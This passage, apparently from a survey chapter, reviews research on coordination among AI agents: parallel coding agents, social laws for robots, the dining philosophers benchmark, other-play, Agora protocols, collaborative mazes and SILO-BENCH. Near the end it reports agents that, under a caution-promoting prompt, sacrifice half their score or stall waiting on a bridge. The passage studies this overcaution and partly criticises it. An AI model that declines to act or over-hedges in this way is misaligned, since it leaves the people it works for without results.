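If agents must work at the same time, the content of their messages matters a great deal. Muku (2026) tested this with an invoice program in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*. One agent changed the field "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents, while another agent, working from the old version, wrote code to add up invoices. Their code merged without a conflict, but the total was wrong or missing unless the second agent had adapted to the change.

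A vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file didn't help Claude Opus 4.8, which failed all 15 attempts, just as it did with no warning. When a planning program told the second agent exactly how the field would change and merged the first agent's work before the second's, all 15 attempts succeeded. So did all 5 attempts with GPT-5-Codex and 3 of 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Muku changed the message's timing, its content and the merge order all at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The test also covers only one kind of change.

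Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, isolated the effect of the message more cleanly. They took 12 functions from Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and changed each one's name, required inputs or type of result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. Each change worked alone, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. With a short message that described the change precisely, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. The message had an unrealistic advantage because software generated it from the finished change, whereas an agent working in parallel would often have to describe code it was still writing.

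The researchers designed those tasks to produce clashes, and real projects may produce far fewer. When Xia and colleagues had agents recreate 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one of 834 runs failed because the two changes were combined. Human developers had already reviewed the original changes and may have removed any clashes, so this result probably understates the problem for agents whose work nobody has reviewed. Still, the low success rates on the designed tasks only show how agents handle clashes and can't tell us how often clashes will occur in real projects.

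A project can also make a promise binding. In Du and colleagues' system, agents respond to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. Once the team adopts a rule, software assigns the reviewer and can reject work that lacks the required evidence. To test whether the rules would remain useful without the agents that wrote them, Du and colleagues gave them to new agents on a new project. The new agents' code passed 25.4% of checks on its behavior with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Writing the rules down, as projects already do in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, thus helped somewhat more than adding enforcement.

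*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a similar approach for individual edits. Agents would declare what they intend to change, and software would check whether the declarations are compatible and enforce them. The main test of the design, on 30 pairs of features from Khatua and colleagues' benchmark, has not yet been run.

Even agents that agree on a good design can fail to carry it out. Mediratta and colleagues found pairs in which each agent left the merging to the other. Other agents created new conflicts by changing details such as quotation marks or the order of imported files. When the researchers showed the agents each other's tasks, 85% of the conversations about shared code named one agent as its owner. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The agents had to negotiate ownership in each run, but a project could assign it by a fixed rule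 before work starts.

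## Published rules for choosing among equally good actions

A project that names an owner for each piece of shared code is choosing between equally good options. Either agent could own the code, as long as both know which one does. If the agents know the rule before they start, they don't have to exchange messages about it. This matters when messages arrive too late, as they did for many of the coding agents, or when the agents can't communicate.

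### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied such rules for mobile robots. One of their examples was a planned building at Stanford where different members of a department would separately program about 100 robots. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate each time two were about to collide, but in a busy building they might have to do so at every step.

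Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that everyone adopts in advance. For instance, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on, and each programmer can still choose their robot's route.

A social law has to stop agents from blocking each other while still letting them do their jobs. Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision, but it would be useless. Shoham and Tennenholtz define this requirement using "focal states", the situations an agent may need to reach. (These are unrelated to Schelling's focal points.) A law is acceptable if an agent in any focal state has a plan guaranteed to take it to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

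Several laws could govern robots on a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. If the robots can't sense each other, they can all follow one circuit that snakes through every point on the grid. They never collide, because they all visit the points in the same order, one step at a time. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot would need 9,999 moves to reach the point directly behind it.

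Robots that can sense their immediate neighbors can do much better, but the law must be designed carefully. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple versions of familiar rules, such as giving way to the right, soon lead to deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. For example, if four robots reach a crossing from four directions, each must give way to the one on its right, so none can move.

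Their solution makes the main paths one-way, so at most two robots can reach a crossing at the same moment, one along a row and one along a column. When that happens, the one on the column goes first. If they arrive at different times, the earlier one goes first. Further rules cover movement inside the blocks between the main paths. As long as there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes about t + 2n steps. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long, but the robots never collide or exchange messages.

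Most of that delay comes from a compulsory wait inside each block. If the robots can start moving again quickly after a stop, designers can drop the wait, and a trip takes perhaps one and a half times as long as it would for a lone robot. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore suggest that giving robots good acceleration might be more useful than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

Finding a suitable law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but designers need to solve the problem only once for each system. When several laws would work, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends one with as few restrictions as possible, because agents can then adapt more easily if their goals or abilities change.

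All these guarantees hold only if the agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. Keeping to the right is in everyone's interest once the others do it, which makes it a convention in Lewis's sense. A compulsory wait is harder to sustain, because a robot programmed to skip it might finish sooner while the others kept waiting.

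### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how much a rule of this kind helps language models, using the dining philosophers puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, every philosopher can pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down any forks, or wait. After eating, a philosopher puts down both forks.

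If all five philosophers pick up the fork on their left at the same time, each holds one fork and needs one that a neighbor is holding. In the experiment, a game counted as deadlocked once every fork was taken and nobody had two, even though a philosopher could still have put a fork down.

Copies of one model filled all five seats. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of games with a prompt that explained the puzzle and asked the philosophers to avoid deadlock. The rates for other models ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 76.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Players that chose actions at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of games, probably because they were less likely than copies of a model to all do the same thing.

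Hasan and BusiReddyGari then added a written rule to Gemini's prompt. Each philosopher has a number from 0 to 4. Even-numbered philosophers always pick up the right fork first, odd-numbered ones always pick up the left first, and nobody picks up a second fork before getting the first.

To see why this parity rule works, suppose all five forks are taken and nobody has two, so each philosopher holds exactly one. If one of them holds the fork on their right, the neighbor on that side can't be holding it as a left fork and must be holding a right fork too. The same is true of each neighbor around the table, so all five hold right forks. By the same reasoning, if one holds a left fork, they all do. But under the rule, a philosopher with only one fork always has the one they pick up first, which is the right fork for philosopher 0 and the left fork for philosopher 1, so this deadlock is impossible.

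The same argument shows how many philosophers can break the rule before deadlock becomes possible. All five can end up holding their right forks only if philosophers 1 and 3 both break the rule, and their left forks only if 0, 2 and 4 all do. A single newcomer who doesn't know the rule therefore can't cause this deadlock. The rule of driving on the right is more fragile, because one driver on the wrong side can cause a crash.

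Hasan and BusiReddyGari also let the philosophers exchange messages before each action. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the philosophers had | Games that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| The parity rule | 0% | 0.73 |
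| Advice to think about what neighbors will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.28 |

One round of messages made almost no difference. The philosophers all announced their plans at the same time, and one who saw a clash could change plans but couldn't tell the others. With three rounds, they could respond to each other and settle on different actions. They carried out their stated plans about 76% of the time. Giving them a memory of the previous three or five steps instead of messages didn't help, and they still deadlocked in 85% to 90% of games.

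Three rounds of messages required four to five times as many model calls, while the rule only added a paragraph to the prompt. The advice to think about neighbors worked nearly as well as the rule, but that prompt also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to pick up a fork at once, which is a rough rule too.

Each 0% in the table comes from only 20 games, so the true rate could be as high as 16%. This matters less for the parity rule, which is proven to work if the philosophers follow it, so the games mainly test whether they do. Gemini seems to have followed it very consistently, since each of its 20 games produced exactly 22 meals in 30 steps.

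However, some philosophers got more of those meals than others. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the parity rule scored 0.41, the lowest in the experiment, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. When two philosophers reached for the same fork, the software always gave it to the lower-numbered one, so the same philosophers probably kept losing. A social law is supposed to leave every agent able to reach its goals, so the parity rule needs another clause about whose turn it is.

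Taking turns also prevents all the agents from reaching at once, but it doesn't ensure that they use their turns well. When the philosophers acted one at a time, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Llama never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games, mostly because its philosophers spent so many turns waiting that time ran out.

The results probably overstate how much a rule would help in other settings. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the rule only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most, and GPT-5.2 had much less room to improve. A table of five is also unusually prone to deadlock. With ten philosophers and no rule, Gemini's deadlock rate was only 10%, since a deadlock requires all ten to hold the fork on the same side.

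### One plan, many programs

The parity rule deals with agents that compete for the same objects. Agents can also get stuck when one waits for a message that another will never send. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a system that prevents this by generating a separate local program for each agent from one overall plan, which a developer writes as a short program. The plan describes a message sequence chart, a standard diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

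In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should look at it. An executor carries out the plan either way. An orchestrator then writes a summary from the executor's result and any reviewer comments. But the orchestrator isn't told whether to expect comments. If it waits for them when the planner has skipped the review, it will wait forever. If it takes messages as they arrive, it may process the result before the comments and depart from the plan.

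ZipperGen solves this by requiring the plan to name one agent as the owner of each decision. The software then adds a message in which the owner tells the other agents involved which option it chose. Here, the planner tells the orchestrator whether there will be a review, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait. Neither a developer nor a language model writing the plan has to add these messages.

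Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs are free of deadlock, meaning the agents can always complete a partly finished run. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The guarantee assumes that loops end and that every call to a model eventually returns an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

Agents can coordinate well and still get the wrong answer, as an experiment with arithmetic shows. Language models had to write a plan for three calculator agents to work out (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), where x was 2 or 3. When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the whole answer should then be 0 under a written convention. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid plan at the first attempt in all ten runs, and all ten plans ran to completion. But four returned −10 because they applied the convention wrongly, treating only the division as 0.

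A plan of this kind fixes far more than a social law, since it specifies every message and who sends it. It suits a company that runs all the agents, or several companies that have agreed on a particular job. Agents that meet without a joint plan need a more general rule.

### Rules for unfamiliar tasks

Nobody can write a parity rule for a task they haven't foreseen, so research on zero-shot coordination between independently made agents looks for rules that don't depend on the task. Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule separate designers should agree on before they know what their agents will have to do. They proposed other-play, which trains agents not to rely on arbitrary choices.

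"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" illustrates the problem of choosing among equally good actions with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players can see.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the 1-point levers and always score 1. An agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different one. If each picks at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that both can identify, so if both pull it they always score 0.9. Ordinary self-play would never lead them to it, because an agent can score 1 with its own copy.

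Other-play finds the 0.9-point lever by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options during training, separately for each player. The agent looks for the strategy that maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategy's instructions for the two players, J is the average score, φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabelings. Relabeling can turn one 1-point lever into any of the nine, so a strategy of pulling it averages 1/9. The 0.9-point lever stays the same under every relabeling, so a strategy of pulling it scores 0.9. It would still be the better choice if it were worth only 0.12 points, because that is more than 1/9.

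Hu and colleagues proved that if one of two designers uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule. Designers who agree to use other-play therefore have no reason to break the agreement, unlike a programmer who might gain by skipping a compulsory wait. The proof assumes that the designers know which options are interchangeable and that nothing outside the game's structure distinguishes those options.

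Language models don't fit the second assumption, because they learn about a task from a description whose wording can make one option stand out. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a game in which one lever scored 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the highest-scoring lever, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either approach would have worked if both models had used it, so having a second good reason to choose a lever made coordination harder.

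### When a signal is worth the risk

The cat-and-dog game can be used to calculate when an agent should rely on a code that its partner might misread. Alice can signal the animal to Bob with the light for free or pay 5 points to show it to him, and his guess wins or loses 10. Let p be the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it. If he always guesses, signaling is worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

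Revealing the animal loses 5 points but lets Bob win 10, for a guaranteed net gain of 5. Signaling is better only if its expected score, 20p − 10, is more than 5, so p, the probability that Bob guesses correctly, must be above 0.75. If the players have no shared code, p is 0.5 and signaling has an expected score of 0. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point, so he should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure.

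Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways. Gemini noted that neither code was inherently better and that revealing the animal would safely earn 5, but decided that turning the light on was an action and would usually stand for the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 took the light as an active warning, which suggested a dog. Both explanations are reasonable, but p was uncertain and neither model treated it that way.

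Gemini at least used its code consistently, so it could coordinate with itself. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy encouraged them to rely on signals they didn't share. As Alice, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in about 75% of cases, but this fell to about 5% when it was told its partner was a copy. Instead, it almost always turned on the light, for both cats and dogs.

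More capable models aren't necessarily better at detecting that they lack a shared code. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which usually revealed the animal, did better than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which always used the light. Extra reasoning had mixed effects in newer models. Claude Opus 5 never revealed the animal at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6% to 11%.

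Hayler and colleagues also tested models that wrote a program for both players before the game. Many of these models tried to use alphabetical order, but they did not all reach the same pairing. Some paired "cat" with "on" as the first item in each list, although "off" comes before "on" alphabetically. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German the dog, *Hund*, comes before the cat, *Katze*.

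A published rule could settle this by specifying, for example, that "on" means the animal whose English name comes first in the alphabet. If Bob followed that rule 95% of the time, signaling would be worth 9 points, compared with 5 for revealing the animal. But someone would have to write the rule before the game, and a standard can't include one for every pair of things an agent might need to signal.

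### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues therefore tried a more general text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. As with other-play, separate developers could agree on it without knowing the task, but Hayler and colleagues add it to their agents' prompts instead of using it in training. Under the definition, agents should avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. They check whether a different, equivalent code could replace their signal, and whether two similar players could swap roles. In the cat-and-dog game, revealing the animal passes this check, but "on means cat" fails because "on means dog" would work just as well.

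The text was tested with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Each model, as Alice, played five games with every model as Bob, including itself.

| What the prompt included | Average score | Lowest and highest average for a combination |
|---|---|---|
| The game's rules only | 3.3 | −1 and 7 |
| Examples of good play in three other games | 4.3 | −1 and 7 |
| The coordination-friendly definition | 5.0 | 5 and 5 |

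With the definition, the players scored exactly 5 in every game. Some combinations had scored higher without it because their signals happened to work, but they could not have known that beforehand. The examples helped less reliably than the definition, perhaps because the models had to work out the principle from them.

In a broader test, two models played nine different games with copies of themselves. The definition reduced coordination failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In the cat-and-dog game, Grok's failure rate fell from 53% to zero and GPT-5.2's from 9% to zero. Several of the other reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Because the partners were copies, the test gives little evidence about how well models from different companies would coordinate.

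The definition helped much less when models wrote programs. In the cat-and-dog game, it raised the average score from −0.5 to 4.5 when programs by different models played together, and in the red-arrow game, it led the programs to choose the lever with the highest reward. It made little difference in most of the other games. Hayler and colleagues found that the models changed their programs in response to the text but rarely handled unusual situations properly.

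In one game, the definition disrupted a habit that had been working. The first player had card 1 or 2 and could signal it with action A or C, or choose a safe action, B, that would earn 8 points if the partner responded sensibly. Without the definition, programs from different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10 because nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. With the definition in the prompt, the average fell to 7.1, lower than if they had all played it safe. The definition treats every unwritten code as unreliable, including reliable ones like this.

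Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the definition repeatedly, keeping versions that helped programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast coordinate in two of the games. The final version is a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations by their partner. It is about two-thirds shorter than the original but helped Grok's programs more. Neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi, where players can't show each other the cards.

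### The cost of playing it safe

The definition lowers scores most when agents play together more than once. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of the signaling game, with levers in place of animals. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 82.7. With it, both scored exactly 50, because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

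Even an arbitrary code is worth trying in that game. If Alice picks one at random in the first round, Bob has an even chance of misreading it, so the average score for that round is zero. But both players learn from the score what the signal meant, so they can earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, for an average total of 90 and a minimum of 80.

Playing safe can also leave agents stuck. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. One has to go first, and it doesn't matter which. With the definition, Grok's average score rose from about −150 to −16, and no bridge collapsed. But its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because the agents often waited for each other to step onto the bridge. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo self-driving cars in a similar standoff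 at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution better than false confidence in a shared code. That view is sensible on the bridge, where a delay loses a few points and a collapse loses 1,000, but less convincing in the ten-round game, where caution halves the score and an early mistake can be corrected with little loss.

The bridge problem requires the kind of rule that the definition discourages. "The lower number goes first" assigns roles that the players could swap, and so does the philosophers' parity rule. These rules work because all the agents have them in advance, so each has reason to expect its partner to follow them. A better definition might therefore make an exception for conventions in a standard that both agents are known to support. In the cat-and-dog game, an agent could then use the standard's code if it was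 more than 75% sure that its partner would follow the code, and otherwise reveal the animal.

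## Agreeing on a protocol during the interaction

When no published standard covers a choice, agents that can exchange messages may be able to agree on a rule themselves, as the dining philosophers did when they had three rounds of messages. But the philosophers all understood English and knew the rules of the puzzle. Two agents with nothing in common couldn't discuss a rule, because neither would understand the other's proposal. How much agents have to share at the start depends partly on what they can learn by trial and error.

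### Trying protocols until one works

Suppose a computer has to print an image but doesn't know which format the printer accepts. It can try one format, check the printed page, and try another if the page is blank or garbled. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) builds a general theory on this idea. A user wants to achieve a goal with the help of a server, which may be any of a large class that use different languages. A referee, which stands for the outside world, decides whether the user has succeeded. In the printer example, the referee would judge the printed page.

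Their central result is that a single strategy can work with every server in the class that is able to help. The strategy tries each possible protocol in order, moving on when the current one seems to be failing. It works under the following conditions.

The server must be helpful, meaning that at least one user strategy can achieve the goal with it. If some computer can use the printer, this one can too, even without knowing the format.

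The user must also be able to sense progress. It has to notice when the current protocol is failing, whichever server it faces, and it must not keep rejecting a protocol that works.

Finally, a failed attempt must not make the goal unreachable. Goldreich and colleagues mostly consider an endless series of jobs, such as printing one document after another, and count the user as successful if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. The server must still be able to help after receiving messages it didn't understand. Being able to reset the server is useful because a reset keeps earlier mistakes from affecting later jobs. The user can also test a protocol on a small job, such as printing one page, before relying on it for a large one.

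The user needs sensing for a task that ends, because it has to know when to stop, but it can sometimes succeed without sensing in an endless series of jobs. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* applies the theory to devices that different people design independently, and finds that some populations of devices can't be compatible without a form of sensing.

The theory grew out of Juba and Sudan's *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), which examines whether two intelligent beings could communicate with no common language or background. They studied a computer trying to get answers from a more powerful one. The weaker computer can detect when it has found the right language by checking the answers.

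Many agents have no such check. The buyer in the pump-seal order might not notice that the date had been misread until the seals failed to arrive, and by then it would be too late to try another format.

### The cost of searching

Goldreich and colleagues present their results as proofs that communication is possible, and they advise against using the strategies as they stand. One reason is that finding the right protocol can take too long. If the unknown details of a protocol amount to 20 yes-or-no choices (20 bits), there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. At one attempt per second, the user would need about 12 days to try them all, and about six days on average to find the right one.

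In general, no strategy does better than this kind of search. For example, a server might ignore every message until it receives a particular 20-bit password. Each wrong guess then rules out only one password, no matter how the user chooses its guesses.

More informative feedback makes the search much shorter. If the server reports the position of the first wrong bit, the user can correct that bit and try again, so it needs at most 21 attempts. MCP's rule about passing tool errors on to the model is useful for the same reason.

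Shared background also shortens the search, because the user can start with the likeliest protocols. If the first candidate is right with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on, the average number of attempts is

p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

If the right protocol is among the first 32 on the user's list, the user needs at most 32 attempts, even though there are more than a million (2²⁰) candidates. Since 32 = 2⁵, the ranking supplies 15 of the 20 bits needed to identify the protocol, and the user has to discover only the other five.

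The ranking helps only if the server's designer made choices that the user considers likely. Juba and Sudan later studied this condition in work on what they called compatible beliefs. The user and the designer each have beliefs about which protocols are natural. The designer builds a server that works efficiently with the users it considers typical, while the user tries protocols according to its own beliefs. The search is short if their beliefs overlap enough, but a user that ranks the right protocol near the bottom will do worse than if it had searched at random. *Communication Amid Uncertainty* similarly traces misunderstanding mainly to uncertainty about what the other side knows or believes.

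Language models get many compatible beliefs from their training. Two models might both expect a European weather report to use English field names and degrees Celsius, for example, so they have few alternatives to try. They can usually skip this search and discuss the protocol in English.

### How Agora turns a conversation into a protocol

Conversation between models is expensive, however, because each message requires a call to a model. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes this as part of an "Agent Communication Trilemma". Communication should be versatile enough for many kinds of message, efficient to run, and portable, meaning developers can support it with little work. A banking standard with fixed fields is efficient and fairly easy to adopt but covers only banking. The Semantic Web's ontologies can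 describe almost anything, but developers must program their agents to use each one. English is versatile and needs little programming, but it costs more to process and is easier to misread.

Marro and colleagues' system, Agora, lets agents start in English and switch to a fixed format for requests they make often. They demonstrated it with two agents. Alice, which ran on Llama 3 405B, managed bookings for guided tours of London. Bob, which ran on GPT-4o, provided weather forecasts. The process had six steps:

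1. Alice asks Bob in English for the forecast on a certain date. Bob looks it up and replies in English.
2. After several such exchanges, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol. It finds none and proposes one.
3. The two agents write a protocol document in plain text. Alice will send a date and a location. Bob will reply with the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimeters, and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
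4. The document gets an identifier called a hash, a short code calculated from its text. Changing the text changes the hash, and no central body has to assign names.
5. Each agent's model writes a routine, a small program that handles its side of the exchange.
6. In later requests, Alice sends the hash, an address where the document is available, and the data. Bob's routine replies without calling the model.

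Other agents can reuse the document. If Bob goes offline, Alice can use it with another weather service. An agent that doesn't recognize the hash can download the document and check that it matches the hash. It can then write its own routine, have its model read the document each time, or reject the protocol. If a routine fails, the agents can go back to English.

The negotiation settled the familiar problem of date formats. Alice's proposal had a field for the date but no format, and Bob specified the year, then the month, then the day. But the finished document left other details open. It defines "temperature" as the predicted temperature for the day, which could mean the high, the low or the average. The location can be any text, and the document's example, "New York", could mean the city or the state. The hash shows that two agents have the same text, but they may still interpret it differently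 in their routines.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents, while an average exchange in English cost 2 cents. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the protocol becomes cheaper overall than English on the third use.

Marro and colleagues then tried Agora in a network of 100 agents that ran on three models. Eighty-five assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food delivery. After three exchanges of the same kind with one service, an assistant looked for an existing protocol. After five, it negotiated a new one. Three databases stored the documents and passed them on.

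The requests cost $7.67 in total, while the same requests cost almost five times as much, $36.23, when the agents used only English. More than half of the $7.67 was still spent on conversations in English. Another 22% was spent on checking whether existing protocols were suitable, 17% on writing routines, and only 6% on negotiating new protocols. The saving depends on repeated requests, so an assistant that orders only one taxi has no reason to write a protocol for it.

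The agents could link several services without a central plan. For example, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked the traffic with another agent. Marro and colleagues call this an emergent protocol, but they had told the agents which others they could contact and at what addresses. They had also chosen HTTPS, the web's secure delivery standard, to carry the messages, and fixed the fields for the hash and the document's address. The agents worked out the form and meaning of individual requests, but they relied on standards that people had written. A2A could provide similar standards.

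The comparison between Agora and English also measured cost rather than accuracy. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both, but with protocols that the researchers wrote themselves. In one task, two agents each held part of the evidence needed to answer a question. They either talked freely or used fixed message types to request information, share evidence and give a final answer. Across five models, the fixed types cut message length by 45% to 73%. Accuracy rose less, from 55.8 to 59.2 out of 100 for Qwen-Plus, the best of the five. For a simple exchange like this, a protocol's main benefit seems to be shorter messages.

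### The opening message

A conversation about a protocol can itself go wrong. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes that two agents had to solve together. Each agent saw a 6×6 grid with about half the cells hidden, and the two views together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move before making it. They could communicate however they liked, apart from a set phrase to announce that they had finished.

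Let a be the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b the distance still left from the agents' last valid position. Their score is

(a − b)/a

Agents score 1 if they reach the goal and 0.75 if they stop two steps short on an eight-step route. The score is negative if they end up farther from the goal than they started.

Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both views. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but with a copy it averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of mazes. The conversations rarely hit the 50-turn limit, so running out of turns doesn't explain the drop.

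Identical training didn't give two copies of Grok 3 a reliable convention for coordinates. In one failure, the first copy described cells as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row), so the second mistook the cell in row 1, column 2 for the one in row 2, column 1. The coordinates of the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order, so agreeing on them didn't expose the mistake. The two views had almost no other cells in common that could have exposed it.

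An agent could in principle find the right system by trial and error. For numbered coordinates, it has to work out whether the row or the column comes first, which of four corners is the origin, and whether counting starts at 0 or 1. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possibilities, or four bits. But the game ends if the agents step into a wall, so they may not get a second attempt, and it is much safer to state the system at the start.

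Some models did this without being told to. When OpenAI's o3 opened a conversation, it explained its coordinates, gave its starting position, asked for the information it lacked and suggested what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant. The difference affected the results when these two models worked together:

| Which model opened | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
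|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 31% |

In a conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still proposed coordinates, but it planned only the next few steps and no longer tried to establish the whole map. GPT-4.1-mini also copied o3, adopting row-and-column coordinates after o3 introduced them.

Davidson and colleagues used this tendency in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't have given them the solution. Bringing in o3 later to rescue a conversation between weak models helped less, especially if they had already talked for a long time.

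A wider analysis of 53 combinations of models fits this account. Combinations that did more to establish common ground, for example by sharing and merging their maps, tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. However, more capable models may be better at both explaining themselves and solving mazes, and the analysis could control for ability only roughly.

### The argument against fixed protocols

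Davidson and colleagues argue that agents can't depend on fixed protocols such as MCP and A2A when they meet strangers, because nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation or force agents that belong to different parties to follow one. They conclude that agents need to be able to communicate flexibly.

They are right that no standards body will foresee every task, but the most useful parts of o3's opening message weren't specific to mazes. A standard could require agents to begin by stating their coordinate system, units and date format, and to confirm their partner's, even if its writers didn't know what the agents would do together. Agora similarly fixes how agents refer to a protocol but leaves its contents to them.

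Enforcement is also less of a problem when agents can talk. An agent can announce the rule it follows, and its partner can then adopt that rule, as GPT-4.1-mini did with o3's coordinates. The partner might still overlook the announcement, as happened with the default value in the Jinja task.

The maze study didn't compare o3's message with a fixed template, so it doesn't show how well a written rule would have worked. The message also described part of the map and suggested a move, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the coordinates. The instructions may have worsened weak models' results by telling them the game was timed and they should hurry. A template that asked each agent to define its coordinates would probably provide some of the benefit without the expense of a stronger model.

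More capable models may need such a template less. Pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 0.99 and did nearly as well on larger mazes. Their few recorded failures were grading errors. GPT-5 wrote cells in the form "r1c2", for row 1 and column 2, which both agents understood but the researchers' software didn't recognize. A published format has an advantage here, because developers of software outside the conversation, such as monitoring or billing tools, can prepare for it in advance.

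### Putting the pieces together

Agents that understand each other's messages may still fail to combine what they have learned. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 copies of a model. The agents decided what to send and to whom, and each had to submit the answer. In the table, success is the share of agents that got it right. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the researchers also gave all the data to a single agent for comparison. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

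| Type of task | Data for two: one agent | Data for two: two agents | Data for ten: one agent | Data for ten: ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate results, such as finding the largest number | 96.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Passing results between neighbors, such as running totals | 90.0% | 62.0% | 73.3% | 22.0% |
| Rearranging all the data, such as sorting | 80.0% | 41.0% | 60.0% | 9.0% |

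The agents often found a sensible pattern of communication without instructions. When 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had to find the largest number, they sent almost all their messages to one agent, which is efficient. When they had to compute running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbors. But on tasks such as sorting, having one agent collect everything made the results worse, because that agent had too much data to handle.

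Liu and colleagues classified the failures in a sample of about 300 runs, some of which had more than one problem. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent submitted after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers. In one of these, 86 of 100 agents agreed, while the rest gave 11 other answers. In 86 runs, agents received all the data but calculated the result incorrectly.

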